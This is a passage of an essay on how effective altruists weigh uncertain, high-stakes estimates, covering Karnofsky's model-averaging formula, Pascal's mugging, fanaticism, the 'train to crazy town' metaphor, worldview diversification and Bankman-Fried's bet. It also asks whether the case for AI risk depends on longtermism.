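This is an average that weights each model by 1/u², so a model ten times as uncertain as another gets a hundredth of its weight. As a model's uncertainty grows, its terms in the numerator and denominator both shrink towards zero, leaving the average of the other models. Colin Rust, a reader of GiveWell's post, pointed out that the normal distribution isn't essential. As long as the errors are uncorrelated and have finite variance, no other weighted average has a smaller variance.

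Now suppose that the person considering the two bets has a poor record as an investor, which suggests losing $20 on a venture like these, give or take $20. The $50 for the coin could hardly be wrong by more than $1, and the $50 for the business could easily be wrong by $60. With these invented numbers,

Coin: (50/1² − 20/20²) ÷ (1/1² + 1/20²) ≈ $50

Business: (50/60² − 20/20²) ÷ (1/60² + 1/20²) ≈ −$13

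The person should take the coin bet and refuse the other one.

The uncertainty in this formula is about the estimate, not about how much the results vary. The result of a coin bet that pays either nothing or $100 is highly variable, but the bet's expected value is almost certain. Karnofsky similarly believed that several of a naive investor's hundred investments would make enormous gains, but that each of the hundred was a bad investment when the investor bought it.

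### The mugger and the 10⁵⁰ lives

In Karnofsky's version of the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $1 and claims to be able to save N lives with it, where N is astronomically large. The claim is surely false, but it's hard to justify a probability of exactly zero. If you put it at one in a trillion, the stranger can promise to save a thousand trillion people, and the expected value of paying is a thousand lives. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

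Almost everyone thinks you should keep the dollar, but it is hard to say why. One possible reason is that there is a limit to how much any outcome can be worth. Karnofsky thought such a limit might be right, but it would also apply to honest offers. He wanted to refuse the stranger and still be happy to pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, which has an expected value of ten lives.

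His framework allows both. One model is the observation that giving money to strangers is often a bad idea and rarely a good one, and the other is a calculation of what the stranger's offer is worth. Corrections could move that calculation almost anywhere, so its distribution is nearly flat and it has almost no effect on the combined estimate. A reliable 10/N has a narrow distribution, so it easily outweighs the rule about strangers. So Karnofsky doesn't have to claim that the stranger's story has an infinitesimal probability.

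He used the same reasoning for a charity whose supporters say that a donation will save the equivalent of 10⁵⁰ lives. People unsure about such a claim often avoid giving it a very low probability for fear of being overconfident. If they settle on one in a million, the donation has an expected value of 10⁴⁴ lives, and they have gone from being confused to being certain that no other charity comes close. They also can't treat every strange claim this way, because two million mutually exclusive claims, each with a probability of at least one in a million, would have a total probability of at least 200%.

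Karnofsky kept the guess of one in a million but let the corrected value of the donation range from almost nothing to 10⁴⁹ lives, giving each factor of ten roughly equal probability. He then combined this with what he expected of donations in general, and the result was very close to that general expectation. He could conclude that the charity was probably nothing extraordinary without knowing how much good an average donation does.

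In these examples, the claim gets more uncertain as it gets larger. Suppose experience suggests that a donation saves one life, with an uncertainty of one, and a speculative calculation gives a larger number, with an uncertainty equal to that number. A calculation of 10 lives raises the combined estimate to 1.09, and a calculation of 1,000 lives raises it to only 1.001. But if the uncertainty stayed at 10 when the calculation rose to 1,000, the combined estimate would be about 10.9, and it would keep rising with the calculation. The cap therefore comes from assuming that wilder claims are proportionately less certain, not from the formula itself. That assumption is very plausible for a mugger's claims.

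Karnofsky didn't want readers to conclude that he rejected long shots. He considered GiveWell one, and he had long thought that reducing global catastrophic risks was a promising cause. A donor who gets to know the people and the problem well enough can reduce the uncertainty, and may then be right to fund something with a very small chance of success. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the supplement and asked him to add that it considered the AI risk it works on highly probable.

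### Rival models

Beckstead liked the informal account but doubted the formula. He imagined two models that give an action a value of 1,000 and 10,000, with uncertainties of 10 and 100. The formula gives

(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) ÷ (1/10² + 1/100²) = 11 ÷ 0.0101 ≈ 1,089

Both models are quite precise relative to their estimates, but the answer is almost the same as the lower estimate. Beckstead thought the higher estimate should dominate, because it implies that the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. He would have expected to average the estimates, weighting each by the probability that its model is right. If the two models were equally likely, the average would be 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,500.

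Karnofsky accepted that this method is correct when only one of the models can be right, but he intended his own models to be complementary. Expert opinion and a charity's track record, for example, can both be informative, and he thought real decisions involve overlapping perspectives like these more often than a choice between rival theories. He also defended 1,089 as reasonable, because the lower estimate is much more certain in absolute terms. He suggested that the case seems odd because the two distributions barely overlap.

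The two estimates overlap so little that the compromise makes no sense. The figure of 1,089 is about nine standard deviations above the lower estimate and 89 below the higher one, so it's practically impossible under both models. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the better diagnosis in the same discussion. When two models give radically different estimates, each with very little uncertainty, one of them is probably badly wrong, and a sensible person would go back and look for the mistake.

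Whether models are rivals or complements matters a great deal for the charity that claims to save 10⁵⁰ lives. Suppose one model values a donation at 10⁴⁴ lives. Anyone who treats that model as a rival to the others, and gives it even a one-in-a-million chance of being right, must expect the donation to save at least 10³⁸ lives. Karnofsky's method avoids this result by treating the calculation as one rough measurement among several. That seems right for a back-of-the-envelope estimate. But "this theory of the future is roughly correct" and "this theory is nonsense" are rivals, and his reply doesn't fully answer Beckstead on arguments of that kind.

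### Counting the same evidence twice

Cotton-Barratt also noticed that the result depends on how a person divides their thinking into models. Suppose model A gives 100 and model B gives 1,000, and they are equally uncertain. Their average is 550. Adding a slight variation on A that also gives about 100 lowers the average to about 400, even though the variation adds little new information.

This is a serious problem for cluster thinking in general. The donor in the previous section preferred vaccines to space research partly because expert opinion and the record of similar charities both favoured them. If the experts formed their opinion by looking at that record, the donor has counted it twice. A general sense that the research is weird could also influence several perspectives at once, and the donor would then mistake one reason for several independent ones.

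Karnofsky agreed that the formula wrongly assumed independence and so exaggerated how much robustness each extra model adds. He thought the best solution was to track covariance, which measures how much the errors of two models vary together. Rust later supplied the general formula, which replaces the separate uncertainties with a matrix of covariances and weights each model in proportion to the sum of its row in the inverse of that matrix. If the errors of A and its variation have a correlation of 0.9, and B is independent of both, the combined estimate is about 538, close to the original 550. Karnofsky noted in the supplement in October 2014 that the simple formula assumes uncorrelated models.

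The correction works if one knows the correlations, but people who compare charities almost never do. They can hardly estimate how much their respect for experts and their dislike of strange plans come from the same source. In practice, it may be more useful to ask whether two perspectives would be wrong for the same reason and, if so, count them as one.

### Alice's thousand dollars

In *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014), Karnofsky described Alice, who is thinking of paying $1,000 for 1% of her friend Bob's startup. Bob wants to build a new smartphone operating system. Jacob Steinhardt designed the probability distributions and calculated the results.

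Alice has three models of what her share would be worth. In the first, she imagines Bob succeeding, in which case the company might sell for $20 billion. She guesses that the chance of this is one in 10,000, which makes her share worth $20,000, but the right figure could easily be anywhere from $20 to $20 million. The second is based on the returns of investors like her, from which she would expect $1,454 after five years. The third is based on the opinions of two friends who have looked at Bob's plan. They are discouraging, and she estimates about $500 from what they say.

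The combined estimate was $960. Steinhardt then made the first model much more optimistic and more uncertain, with an estimated value of $10⁵⁰, and the combined estimate fell slightly to $896. When he instead made the first model more robust, so that Alice was 80% sure her share was worth at least $10,000, the combined estimate rose to $6,569. Karnofsky took this to show that a model's robustness matters more than the size of its estimate.

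Cotton-Barratt objected that these figures were medians. A median is the middle of a distribution, while expected value is the mean, and the two can differ enormously when a distribution includes small chances of huge values. Karnofsky conceded that he should have said so, added a disclaimer, and published the means:

| Estimate of what Alice's $1,000 becomes | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's chance of success, alone | $22,545 | About $156 billion |
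| Returns of similar investors, alone | $1,456 | $2,463 |
| Friends' opinions, alone | $512 | $2,495 |
| All three combined | $961 | $5,289 |
| Combined, with the first made wilder | $896 | $5,310 |
| Combined, with the first made more robust | $6,569 | $11,674 |

The two columns support opposite decisions for Alice. By the median, she would lose a little money, but by the mean, her investment is worth five times what she pays, and someone who maximises expected value should use the mean. Karnofsky's point about robustness still holds, however, because the more robust version doubled the mean. The wilder version raised it by only $21, although Cotton-Barratt thought it had more than doubled the mean.

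Cotton-Barratt raised another technical objection, which undermines the claim that very uncertain models do no harm. Steinhardt had combined the models by taking the geometric mean of their probability densities. For two models, this means multiplying the heights of the two curves at each point, taking the square root, and rescaling so that the total probability is 100%. An advantage of this method is that Alice gets the same answer whether she updates her models on new information before or after combining them. Multiplying the curves without taking the square root would count information that the models share once for each model.

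But taking the square root also flattens the curve. Suppose a sensible model gives a charity a one-in-1,000 chance of being worth more than 1,000 units, with a density that falls as 1/x² from x = 1 upwards. Someone then combines it with a flat density from 1 to 10⁴⁹. The geometric mean falls only as 1/x, which spreads the probability equally over each factor of ten. The chance of a value above 1,000 is now 46/49, so a model with almost no information has raised it from 0.1% to about 94%. If one multiplies the densities without taking the square root, the flat model changes almost nothing, but the independence problem returns.

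Steinhardt agreed and explained that they had originally multiplied the densities, then forgot to update the text when they switched methods. Karnofsky accepted that geometric averaging could fail in this way, though he thought it usually kept the properties he cared about. He had already said that the model was very poorly suited to making actual decisions and might never be ready for that.

### The astronomers again

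Wiblin complained that, in his example, discovering that the universe is 10²² times larger leaves the ranking of a space charity unchanged. With a formula, the result is worse. If the discovery multiplies both the charity's estimated value and the uncertainty of that estimate by 10²², the estimate's weight falls by a factor of 10⁴⁴. The combined figure then moves closer to that of an ordinary charity, so discovering 100 billion galaxies makes space colonisation look slightly less worthwhile.

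Measuring the estimates in factors of ten avoids this. The discovery then adds 22 to the estimate and leaves its uncertainty unchanged, since nobody doubts the astronomers. If the estimate has a tenth of the weight, the combined value rises by a factor of 10^2.2, or about 160. But on this scale the mugger can also raise the combined value by adding zeros, unless each zero makes the claim less believable. Whether the discovery or the mugger's claim can raise the combined value therefore depends on the scale, and the formula doesn't determine which scale to use.

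Karnofsky thought people could guard against ignoring scale by dividing the work. Some should explore whatever seems to have the highest stakes and try to strengthen the case for it, so that the case no longer depends on one shaky estimate. This is sensible if there is time, but it leaves open what to do about a claim that is very important, only moderately uncertain, and urgent.

### The winner of a noisy contest

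Even someone who rejects Karnofsky's formula has a reason to distrust very high estimates. Suppose a donor compares 100 charities that each save ten lives per $100,000. The donor's estimates are typically off by one life for the fifty charities that are well understood, and by ten lives for the other fifty. By chance alone, the highest estimate in the first group will be about 12 lives, and the highest in the second about 32. If the donor gives $100,000 to the charity with the highest estimate, it will save ten lives instead of the estimated 32.

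Smith and Winkler described this problem formally in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Even if every estimate is unbiased, choosing the highest one selects for errors in its favour. Their remedy was to start with an expectation about what charities are generally like and pull each estimate towards it. When all the distributions are normal, this is the same weighted average as Karnofsky's. If the donor expects charities to save ten lives, give or take two, the estimate of 12 becomes 11.6 and the estimate of 32 becomes 10.8, which reverses their order.

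Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by an analyst who had led the work on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness models, argues that setting that expectation requires a long record of estimates to compare with results, which philanthropists rarely have. It adds that inventing the missing numbers doesn't help, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." The former analyst thought Karnofsky's adjustments were good critical thinking under a misleading mathematical name. The essay still recommends looking at an opportunity through several models, but it offers no formula for combining them.

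The weights can make a large difference even when there is data. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) discusses a reanalysis of GiveWell's figures that averages a model based on direct evidence with one based on indirect evidence. For one programme, the indirect model had the lower variance and got three quarters of the weight, which cut the estimated benefits by about 20%. Other weights could have cut GiveWell's earlier estimates by about 50% or raised them by about 40%.

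GiveWell considered the optimizer's curse in December 2023, after a critic, Noah Haber, proposed ranking programmes by a cautious figure such as the 20th percentile of their possible cost-effectiveness. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* rejects the idea because GiveWell's staff already adjust the inputs, so a further penalty would count the same doubts twice. For example, one trial found that treating children for worms raised their adult income by 10%, and GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect. GiveWell also noted that a computer simulation can vary the quantities in a model but can't reveal that its structure is wrong. To catch such errors, it relies on expert opinion, track records and other outside perspectives. It admitted that it had no settled way to weigh these, so nearly ten years after Karnofsky's supplement it was still doing cluster thinking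 by judgment.

### What it costs to resist tiny probabilities

Philosophers have studied a version of the problem in which the probabilities and payoffs are known. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives you 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and hardly changes the risk, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, you die that night holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

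Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has one of three unattractive implications. On a reckless theory, it is worth giving up any sure gain, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough prize. On a timid theory, it is sometimes not worth taking a tiny extra risk to make the prize vastly larger. On the third kind of theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

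Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Most people who want to refuse the devil will choose timidity, and one way to be timid is to set such a limit. Suppose saving 1,000 lives has the greatest value possible. You would then prefer a 90% chance of saving two people to saving one for certain, but prefer saving 1,000 for certain to a 90% chance of saving 2,000, even though the odds and proportions are the same. A limit can also make your duties depend on distant events. If enough wonderful things had happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world would already be near the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost no value.

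Another way is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, but one can divide almost any outcome into more specific ones that fall below it. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into many slightly different decades, each extremely unlikely, and a person who ignored them all would see no value in the offer. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by almost ignoring the best and worst extremes of a gamble as a whole, but the revised theory is still timid and has the same kinds of drawbacks.

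Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* concludes that we should accept the tiny probabilities. He calls this view fanaticism, and it is nearly the same as recklessness. In his main example, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or buy a minuscule chance that research into an exotic form of matter lets infinitely many happy lives exist. He admits that choosing the research seems wrong to him too, but he gives little weight to intuitions about small probabilities because people are bad at judging them. In one experiment, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Jeffrey Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines two arguments for fanaticism that rely on remote events. Wilkinson later defended one of them against Russell's objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

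Karnofsky's formula doesn't avoid this trilemma, because it applies to unreliable estimates and the devil's odds are exact. Someone willing to pay for a reliable 10/N chance, however large N gets, is already close to being reckless. The formula implies only that such offers hardly ever occur in practice, since nobody has reliable evidence for a probability of one in 10⁵⁰. That is a good practical reason to ignore muggers, but not to ignore a risk of one in a hundred.

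Being unsure which theory is correct doesn't help either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if you weigh the theories by expected utility, any confidence in recklessness, however slight, makes you reckless. The same thing happened above, when a one-in-a-million credence in a rival model made the charity worth 10³⁸ lives. Christian Tarsney has proposed a way out that a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism* calls permissivism. On this view, your preferences can have gaps, so you aren't rationally required to take the long shot or to refuse it. A donor could then rationally either keep the dollar or give it.

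## What is the train to crazy town, and where can one get off?

Open Philanthropy had billions of dollars to give away, so its staff had to decide how far to follow strange arguments while philosophers were still debating them. Cotra was working on how to divide the budget when she spoke to Wiblin and Harris for an interview published in January 2021. One part of the foundation, which she called near-termist, compared hundreds of options, such as cutting air pollution in India, by how many lives each dollar would improve. The longtermist part tried to reason out what could matter most, and often settled on problems that only about ten people were working on.

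Cotra pictured moral reasoning as "a train going to crazy town". Each stop is a conclusion, and the reasoning that leads to it also leads to a stranger one. At an early stop, passengers might agree to choose a 1% chance of saving a thousand people over the certainty of saving one. At a later stop, if an animal's welfare counts for even 0.001% of a human's, Cotra said, most near-termist effort should go to animals, because there are so many of them and they live in such bad conditions. The next stop is astronomical waste, where reducing existential risk becomes the only thing that matters. Near-termists get off before that stop, while longtermists stay on. Cotra warned that there might be further stops.

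People who get off the train still value the future. Cotra's near-termist colleagues funded Target Malaria, a project that aims to eradicate the disease, partly because it would spare people who haven't been born yet. But they aren't willing to drop every other goal because of one philosophical argument. Cotra described this as regressing to normality, much as Karnofsky had in 2014.

The enormous numbers at the astronomical waste stop depend on humanity eventually becoming very safe, perhaps by settling many star systems, and not just on its potential to last a long time. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in every century, forever. Humanity can then expect to survive nine more centuries on average, and removing all the risk from this century would raise that to ten. The gain would still be one century if the constant risk were 1% or 50%, because the people who survive this century have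 to face the next one. Cotra said that this eventual safety was an important part of the case, and that Open Philanthropy wasn't convinced by longtermism without it.

In an online discussion of the interview by Wiblin and Harris, a listener complained that Cotra had made longtermism sound as if it depended on wanting as many happy people as possible. Someone who sees no value in creating extra people can still want to prevent a dictatorship that would last a million years. The listener later asked her about this and found that they basically agreed.

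### The later stops

Cotra had three further stops in mind. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who also worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote his doctoral thesis about them, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022).

The doomsday argument starts from how early we seem to be. As Preposterous Universe's *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation* puts it, civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if it will last for millions of years, it is surprising that we find ourselves so near the beginning. Suppose you think it equally likely that 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. About 100 billion have been born so far. If you treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives, you are a thousand times more likely to be roughly the 100 billionth person born if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion. The odds of the larger total therefore fall from even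 to a thousand to one against.

One reply is that you were also more likely to exist at all if more people exist. The longer history contains a thousand times as many people, so in this simple example the two effects cancel exactly. Carlsmith prefers this way of reasoning, but it has odd results too. In one thought experiment, you wake up alone in a white room and read on the wall that God tossed a fair coin, then created one person if it landed heads and a million if it landed tails. By the same logic, you should be almost certain that it landed tails, although you know nothing else about the toss. Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting that conclusion.

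According to the simulation argument, if most people with experiences like yours are living in computer simulations, you probably are too. Carlsmith doesn't conclude that we are simulated, only that you can't confidently believe both that most such people are simulated and that you aren't. The argument is awkward for longtermists, because a civilisation that fills the galaxy with digital minds could also run a great many simulations of its own past. If we are in one of those, our descendants will probably never fill a galaxy, since simulating all of them would take too much computing power.

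Infinity causes the most trouble. If the universe is infinite, it may already contain infinite happiness, and adding a few trillion happy lives wouldn't make the total any larger. An action might also have an infinite effect. *The Last Stop on the Crazy Train* gives the example of religions that teach that people can spend forever in hell. If you think there is any chance that one of them is right, perhaps you should spend all your time converting people, because an infinite hell outweighs even the galaxy full of happy people that outweighed the bednets. *The Last Stop on the Crazy Train* also points out that destinations like this one often lie in completely opposite directions.

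Cotra was more willing to go all in on astronomical waste before she thought about the later stops. They took her somewhere stranger than she was comfortable with, which made her more sympathetic to people who had felt the same way one stop earlier. She hadn't refuted any of the arguments, but it is reasonable to trust a method of reasoning less after finding that it breaks down. This one may still be reliable in more ordinary cases, but it breaks down not far beyond astronomical waste, so its conclusions there are worth checking.

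### Can anyone get off?

If Cotra could get off because she felt uncomfortable, she didn't need a principle to do it. *Getting on a different train* (2022) argues that no such principle is available, and that the train may not stop before crazy town. The argument comes from a 1996 paper by the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose that people in world A keep their promises, look after their families and respect one another's rights, and that world B is worse in all these ways. Suppose also that well-being is added to B a little at a time, for instance by adding happy people. If B eventually becomes the better world, then enough well-being outweighs everything else, and the train keeps going. If B never becomes better, the people added late must count for almost nothing.

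If A's advantages are worth 100 points and each happy person is worth one, B overtakes A when the 101st person arrives. Letting each person count for less than the one before may only delay this. If the second is worth half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on, B still wins after about 10⁴³ people. The value has to fall faster to keep A ahead for ever. If each person counts half as much as the previous one, their total never reaches two points, but then the thirtieth person is worth about two billionths of a point.

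That is a terrible result for effective altruists, who started out by objecting that people care no more about a million deaths than about a thousand. They often reply that they are unsure which moral theory is right and give some weight to several. But if they weigh each theory by its probability and its stakes, the theory with the largest stakes again outweighs the others, which is the fanaticism problem from the previous section.

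Cowen's dilemma depends on an assumption called universal domain, which is that a moral theory can compare any two options. *Getting on a different train* proposes giving this up. Some values may not be comparable, so that beyond a certain point neither of two options is better and people have to use their judgment. Utilitarian reasoning would then be like an economist's model, which is useful for questions such as rent control but unreliable when applied to the whole universe. The essay expresses more than 60% confidence in something like this view, and borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's remark that it can be entirely principled to insist on drawing a line even if there may be no principled place to draw it.

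This is a good answer for a donor, who has to choose between a few real options and doesn't need a theory that ranks every possible world. But a longtermist who refuses to spend their life on the small chance of saving people from an infinite hell has got off the train by judgment, just like the near-termist who got off one stop earlier. So neither can tell someone who gives only to their home town that the argument obliges them to keep going.

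Some people refuse to board the train at all. Stephen Bush of the *Financial Times* noticed that the arguments in *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill, seemed to imply that he was wrong to remain childless. MacAskill explicitly denied this, but Bush still felt he was being sold a thought experiment that MacAskill himself didn't wholly accept.

### Not a train

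Carlsmith used the metaphor in his thesis, but in *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023) he objected to both "crazy" and "train". He thought that calling an idea crazy judges it before anyone has thought about it, and suggests that the only choices are to reject it or go mad. The word "train" bothered him more, because a train runs along one track, stops in a fixed order and pulls its passengers along. He thought there were many ways into these problems, and that people who reject longtermism can still run into them. He also thought that the reasoning has no single end point, and that often the tools for reasoning just stop working.

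A colleague suggested "the wilderness" as an alternative to the train metaphor, with many paths and a traveller who may get lost or eaten. Carlsmith thought this was better, though it still puts the traveller in one place at a time, while a person can give different ideas different weights. He treats a strange argument as a clue that he is confused about something and might learn from it. Before changing his life because of one, he wants to feel that he really understands it and is thoroughly convinced.

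That is probably the most useful correction to Cotra's picture, because it separates whether an idea is worth studying from whether it is worth funding. The simulation argument, for example, might deserve ten years of a philosopher's time but no money from a foundation. Carlsmith also warned Wiblin and colleagues that otherwise rigorous people tend to lower their standards and start making things up when they talk about simulations. He thought unfamiliar subjects called for more care than usual, since fewer people are around to correct mistakes.

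### Dividing the money

In December 2016, Karnofsky proposed his own answer, worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview one finds highly plausible. A worldview here is a mixture of moral and factual beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. This approach applies his 2014 cap to a budget by limiting each worldview to a share of it, however high the stakes are according to that worldview.

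Suppose a foundation has $100 million. Its staff are 90% confident in a near-termist worldview and 10% confident in a longtermist one, and if the longtermist one is right, a million times as much is at stake. Cotra described three ways to divide the money. The staff could multiply confidence by stakes, which gives 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 for longtermism and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for near-termism, so longtermism gets everything. They could divide the money by confidence alone, with $90 million for near-termism and $10 million for longtermism. Or they could ask what deal the two worldviews would have made if each had been a person with a share of the money and no knowledge of the world.

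She called such deals fairness agreements. A longtermist might promise to hand over their share if existential risk turned out to be tiny, in return for extra money if it was high. If the worst danger anyone could find was an asteroid with a one-in-ten-million chance of hitting us, it would seem unfair for longtermists to keep their share. But it's difficult to work out what people who knew nothing would have expected. There are a vast number of stars for our descendants to settle, but there could have been infinitely many, so it's hard to say whether longtermists got lucky.

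Cotra wanted a mix of the three methods. According to a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Karnofsky expected in 2018 that Open Philanthropy would probably recommend at least half of its available capital for longtermist causes. Near-termists find those causes too strange, but this split would still leave a lot of money for bednets and chicken welfare.

### Chappell's sub-agents

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives the fullest recent defence of this approach in *The train to crazy town* (2026). He argues that people should form their beliefs freely and feel no obligation to act on them. He finds that his undergraduate ethics students reason worst about eating meat and giving to charity, because they feel they must defend what they already do. A student who could say "I don't do as much as I should" could consider the arguments honestly.

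Chappell proposes that people and institutions decide how to act by imagining a group of sub-agents. One looks after shrimp, another the distant future, and another the most reliable ways to help people alive now. Each gets resources roughly in proportion to how credible its worldview is. A moral theory then guides a sub-agent, never the whole person. Chappell claims only that, given how unreliable our reasoning is, it's hard to be confident that a different policy would be better. He also points out that ignoring shrimp and future people altogether isn't cautious, because it requires extreme confidence that they don't matter.

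Diminishing returns can't replace sub-agents, because they spread money widely only when the stakes are similar. They do give a maximiser a reason to diversify, since the first million dollars spent on a problem usually does more good than the hundredth. Suppose that each doubling of a cause's budget does the same additional amount of good. The maximiser should then divide the money in proportion to the stakes. If one cause has twice as much at stake as the other, it gets $67 million of a $100 million budget. If it has a million times as much at stake, the other cause gets about $100. So diminishing returns would still let the distant future take nearly everything. Chappell's proposal prevents this because it rests on distrust of the stakes themselves.

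His rule is less strict than it looks. He wants society as a whole to have a balanced portfolio, but he accepts that an individual might do best by putting everything into a cause that everyone else neglects. A foundation that spends a billion dollars a year could make the same argument, since that is only about a thousandth of 1% of the world's economic output. If a schoolteacher and a billionaire can both give everything to shrimp welfare, it isn't clear whom the rule restrains. The best answer is that a billion dollars is a lot within a neglected field, and a funder of that size can distort the field it funds.

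Somebody also has to decide which worldviews are credible enough to get a sub-agent. Chappell calls this a judgment call that no algorithm can settle, and adds that a mistake does little harm, because a worldview that shouldn't have been included gets only a small share. That holds for worldviews included by mistake, but one wrongly left out gets nothing, and the people deciding are usually the donors and staff, who already have worldviews of their own. They could also divide longtermism into separate sub-agents for AI, pandemics and nuclear war and rate each as a worldview in its own right, in which case longtermism may end up with three shares. Karnofsky's formula had the same problem with near-duplicate models.

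Chappell welcomes speculation that gives people more options and protects against more kinds of disaster, but he thinks people should only discuss, and not act on, speculation that narrows their options or has them break basic norms. His examples of the second kind are betting the world's existence, forcing people into pleasure machines, stealing to give to charity, and assassination. Someone persuaded by an argument for murder can't tell whether it is sound, and unsound ones are far more common, so he thinks almost anyone who acts on such an argument should expect to do harm. He suggests testing a case by asking whether common sense would recognise it as an exception, as it does when someone lies to a murderer about where the victim is hiding.

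Chappell applies this to people who say that calling AI an existential risk incites violence against the heads of AI companies. The stakes in politics are also high, and most people believe this without supporting assassination. He denies that rejecting consequentialism would help, because most of its opponents also allow terrible acts when enough is at stake. The belief that violence would make things worse is what matters, and he thinks the evidence for it is very strong.

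This advice is sound for murder, but it is less clear how to apply it to a proposal such as a worldwide ban on advanced AI, which would protect against one disaster by taking away options that many people want. The common-sense test also has a bad record in some of the cases that matter most. Many respectable people in the slave states would have denied that helping a slave to escape was a legitimate exception to the law against theft, and Chappell himself lists slavery among the disasters that people allowed by deferring to convention. Still, a rule that stops many deluded assassins is probably worth having even if it occasionally holds back someone who is right to act, because very few people who think they are that exception are correct.

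### Double or nothing

Chappell's example of someone who never got off the train is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was for a time one of the largest donors to longtermist causes. In a March 2022 interview, Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to take the bet repeatedly, with some caveats, such as that the two worlds must not interact.

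If the world is worth 1, a single round is worth 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, a gain of 2%. After ten rounds the expected value is

1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22

so the bet looks 22% better than leaving the world alone. But there is only something left if all ten rounds succeed, and the chance of that is

0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. In roughly one case in 840 there are 1,024 worlds, and in the other 839 there is nothing. Every further round raises the expected value by another 2% and nearly halves the chance that anybody is alive to enjoy it. Cowen asked whether this wouldn't simply gamble humanity out of existence. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

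A gambler playing this game with money would bet only a small part of it each round. With even odds and a 51% chance of winning, the bet should be 2% of the gambler's money under the Kelly criterion, the standard rule for making wealth grow over the long run. Each bet in Cowen's game stakes the whole world, so deciding to stop matters more than any calculation about the next round, yet a pure maximiser of expected value never has a reason to stop.

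FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had used billions of dollars in customer deposits to pay his trading firm's debts and to fund investments, political donations and other things. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Two months before the collapse, Karnofsky published an essay warning that effective altruism is about maximising, and that maximising is dangerous. Someone who maximises one thing will sacrifice everything else for it, he argued, which is a terrible idea unless they are very sure they have picked the right thing. He thought that pluralism and moderation mostly kept effective altruists out of trouble. *Getting on a different train* quotes his remark that many of them sounded much more one-dimensional than they acted. That is reassuring about most people, but it means the community was protected because its members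 didn't fully live by what they said, which is no protection against someone who does.

The fraud differed from Cowen's game, which has known odds and no victims who were promised that their money was safe. A competent maximiser would have counted the customers' losses and the harm to every cause Bankman-Fried supported, and might well have left the deposits alone. Many people commit fraud without any interest in philosophy, and thousands of effective altruists calculate expected values without stealing anything, so a single case can't show how much his philosophy contributed.

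Karnofsky's example of the drunk counts against the defence that Bankman-Fried merely calculated badly. The drunk calculates badly too, and can't use his impaired judgment to find the mistake. If a style of reasoning is safe only for people who never make large errors in their own favour, it isn't safe for a person with billions of dollars and nobody to overrule him. A flat rule against taking customers' money would have worked even if all his estimates had been wrong.

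### Is AI risk on this line at all?

You can take AI risk seriously without accepting the astronomical waste argument, although people often place AI risk beyond it, near the end of the route. If there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone within a few decades, it threatens readers and their children, who can object to that without a theory about the value of future galaxies. *A case against strong longtermism* attributes this view to Scott Alexander and the journalist Matthew Yglesias. The forecaster Eli Lifland disagrees, arguing that if we ignore future generations, reducing existential risk isn't much more effective than the best near-termist charities, so longtermism may be needed to put it first.

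At the earlier figure of $5,500 a life, $1 billion spent on bednets saves about 180,000 children. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the same $1 billion spent on AI safety saves as many lives in expectation if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 44,000. For a rich government that normally spends $1 million to save a life, a reduction of one in eight million would be enough to match its usual spending.

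Nobody has measured how much $1 billion would reduce the chance of extinction. Hoping for a reduction of one in 44,000 doesn't seem absurd if the risk is several per cent and few people are working on it, but a sceptic could easily put the figure ten times lower, in which case bednets would be a better use of the money. So Lifland has a point about donors who are choosing between AI safety and the most effective charities in the world. Alexander and Yglesias are right about nearly everybody else, including voters and governments, who don't hold their other spending to nearly so high a standard.

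Cotra's own career fits this. She got off the train before the point where astronomical waste outweighs every other consideration, and she later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in technical AI safety, as The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* notes. The two are consistent because the strange part of the case for AI risk is mainly a claim about what machines will do, and a person with ordinary morals can still be unsure whether to believe it.

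## When is it reasonable to ignore an argument one cannot refute?

Scott Alexander thinks that in some fields, most people should not decide what to believe by reading the arguments on both sides and choosing the better one. A person who is unsure about the case for AI risk could try to settle the question this way. Alexander explained his view in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he reposted with slight edits on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019.

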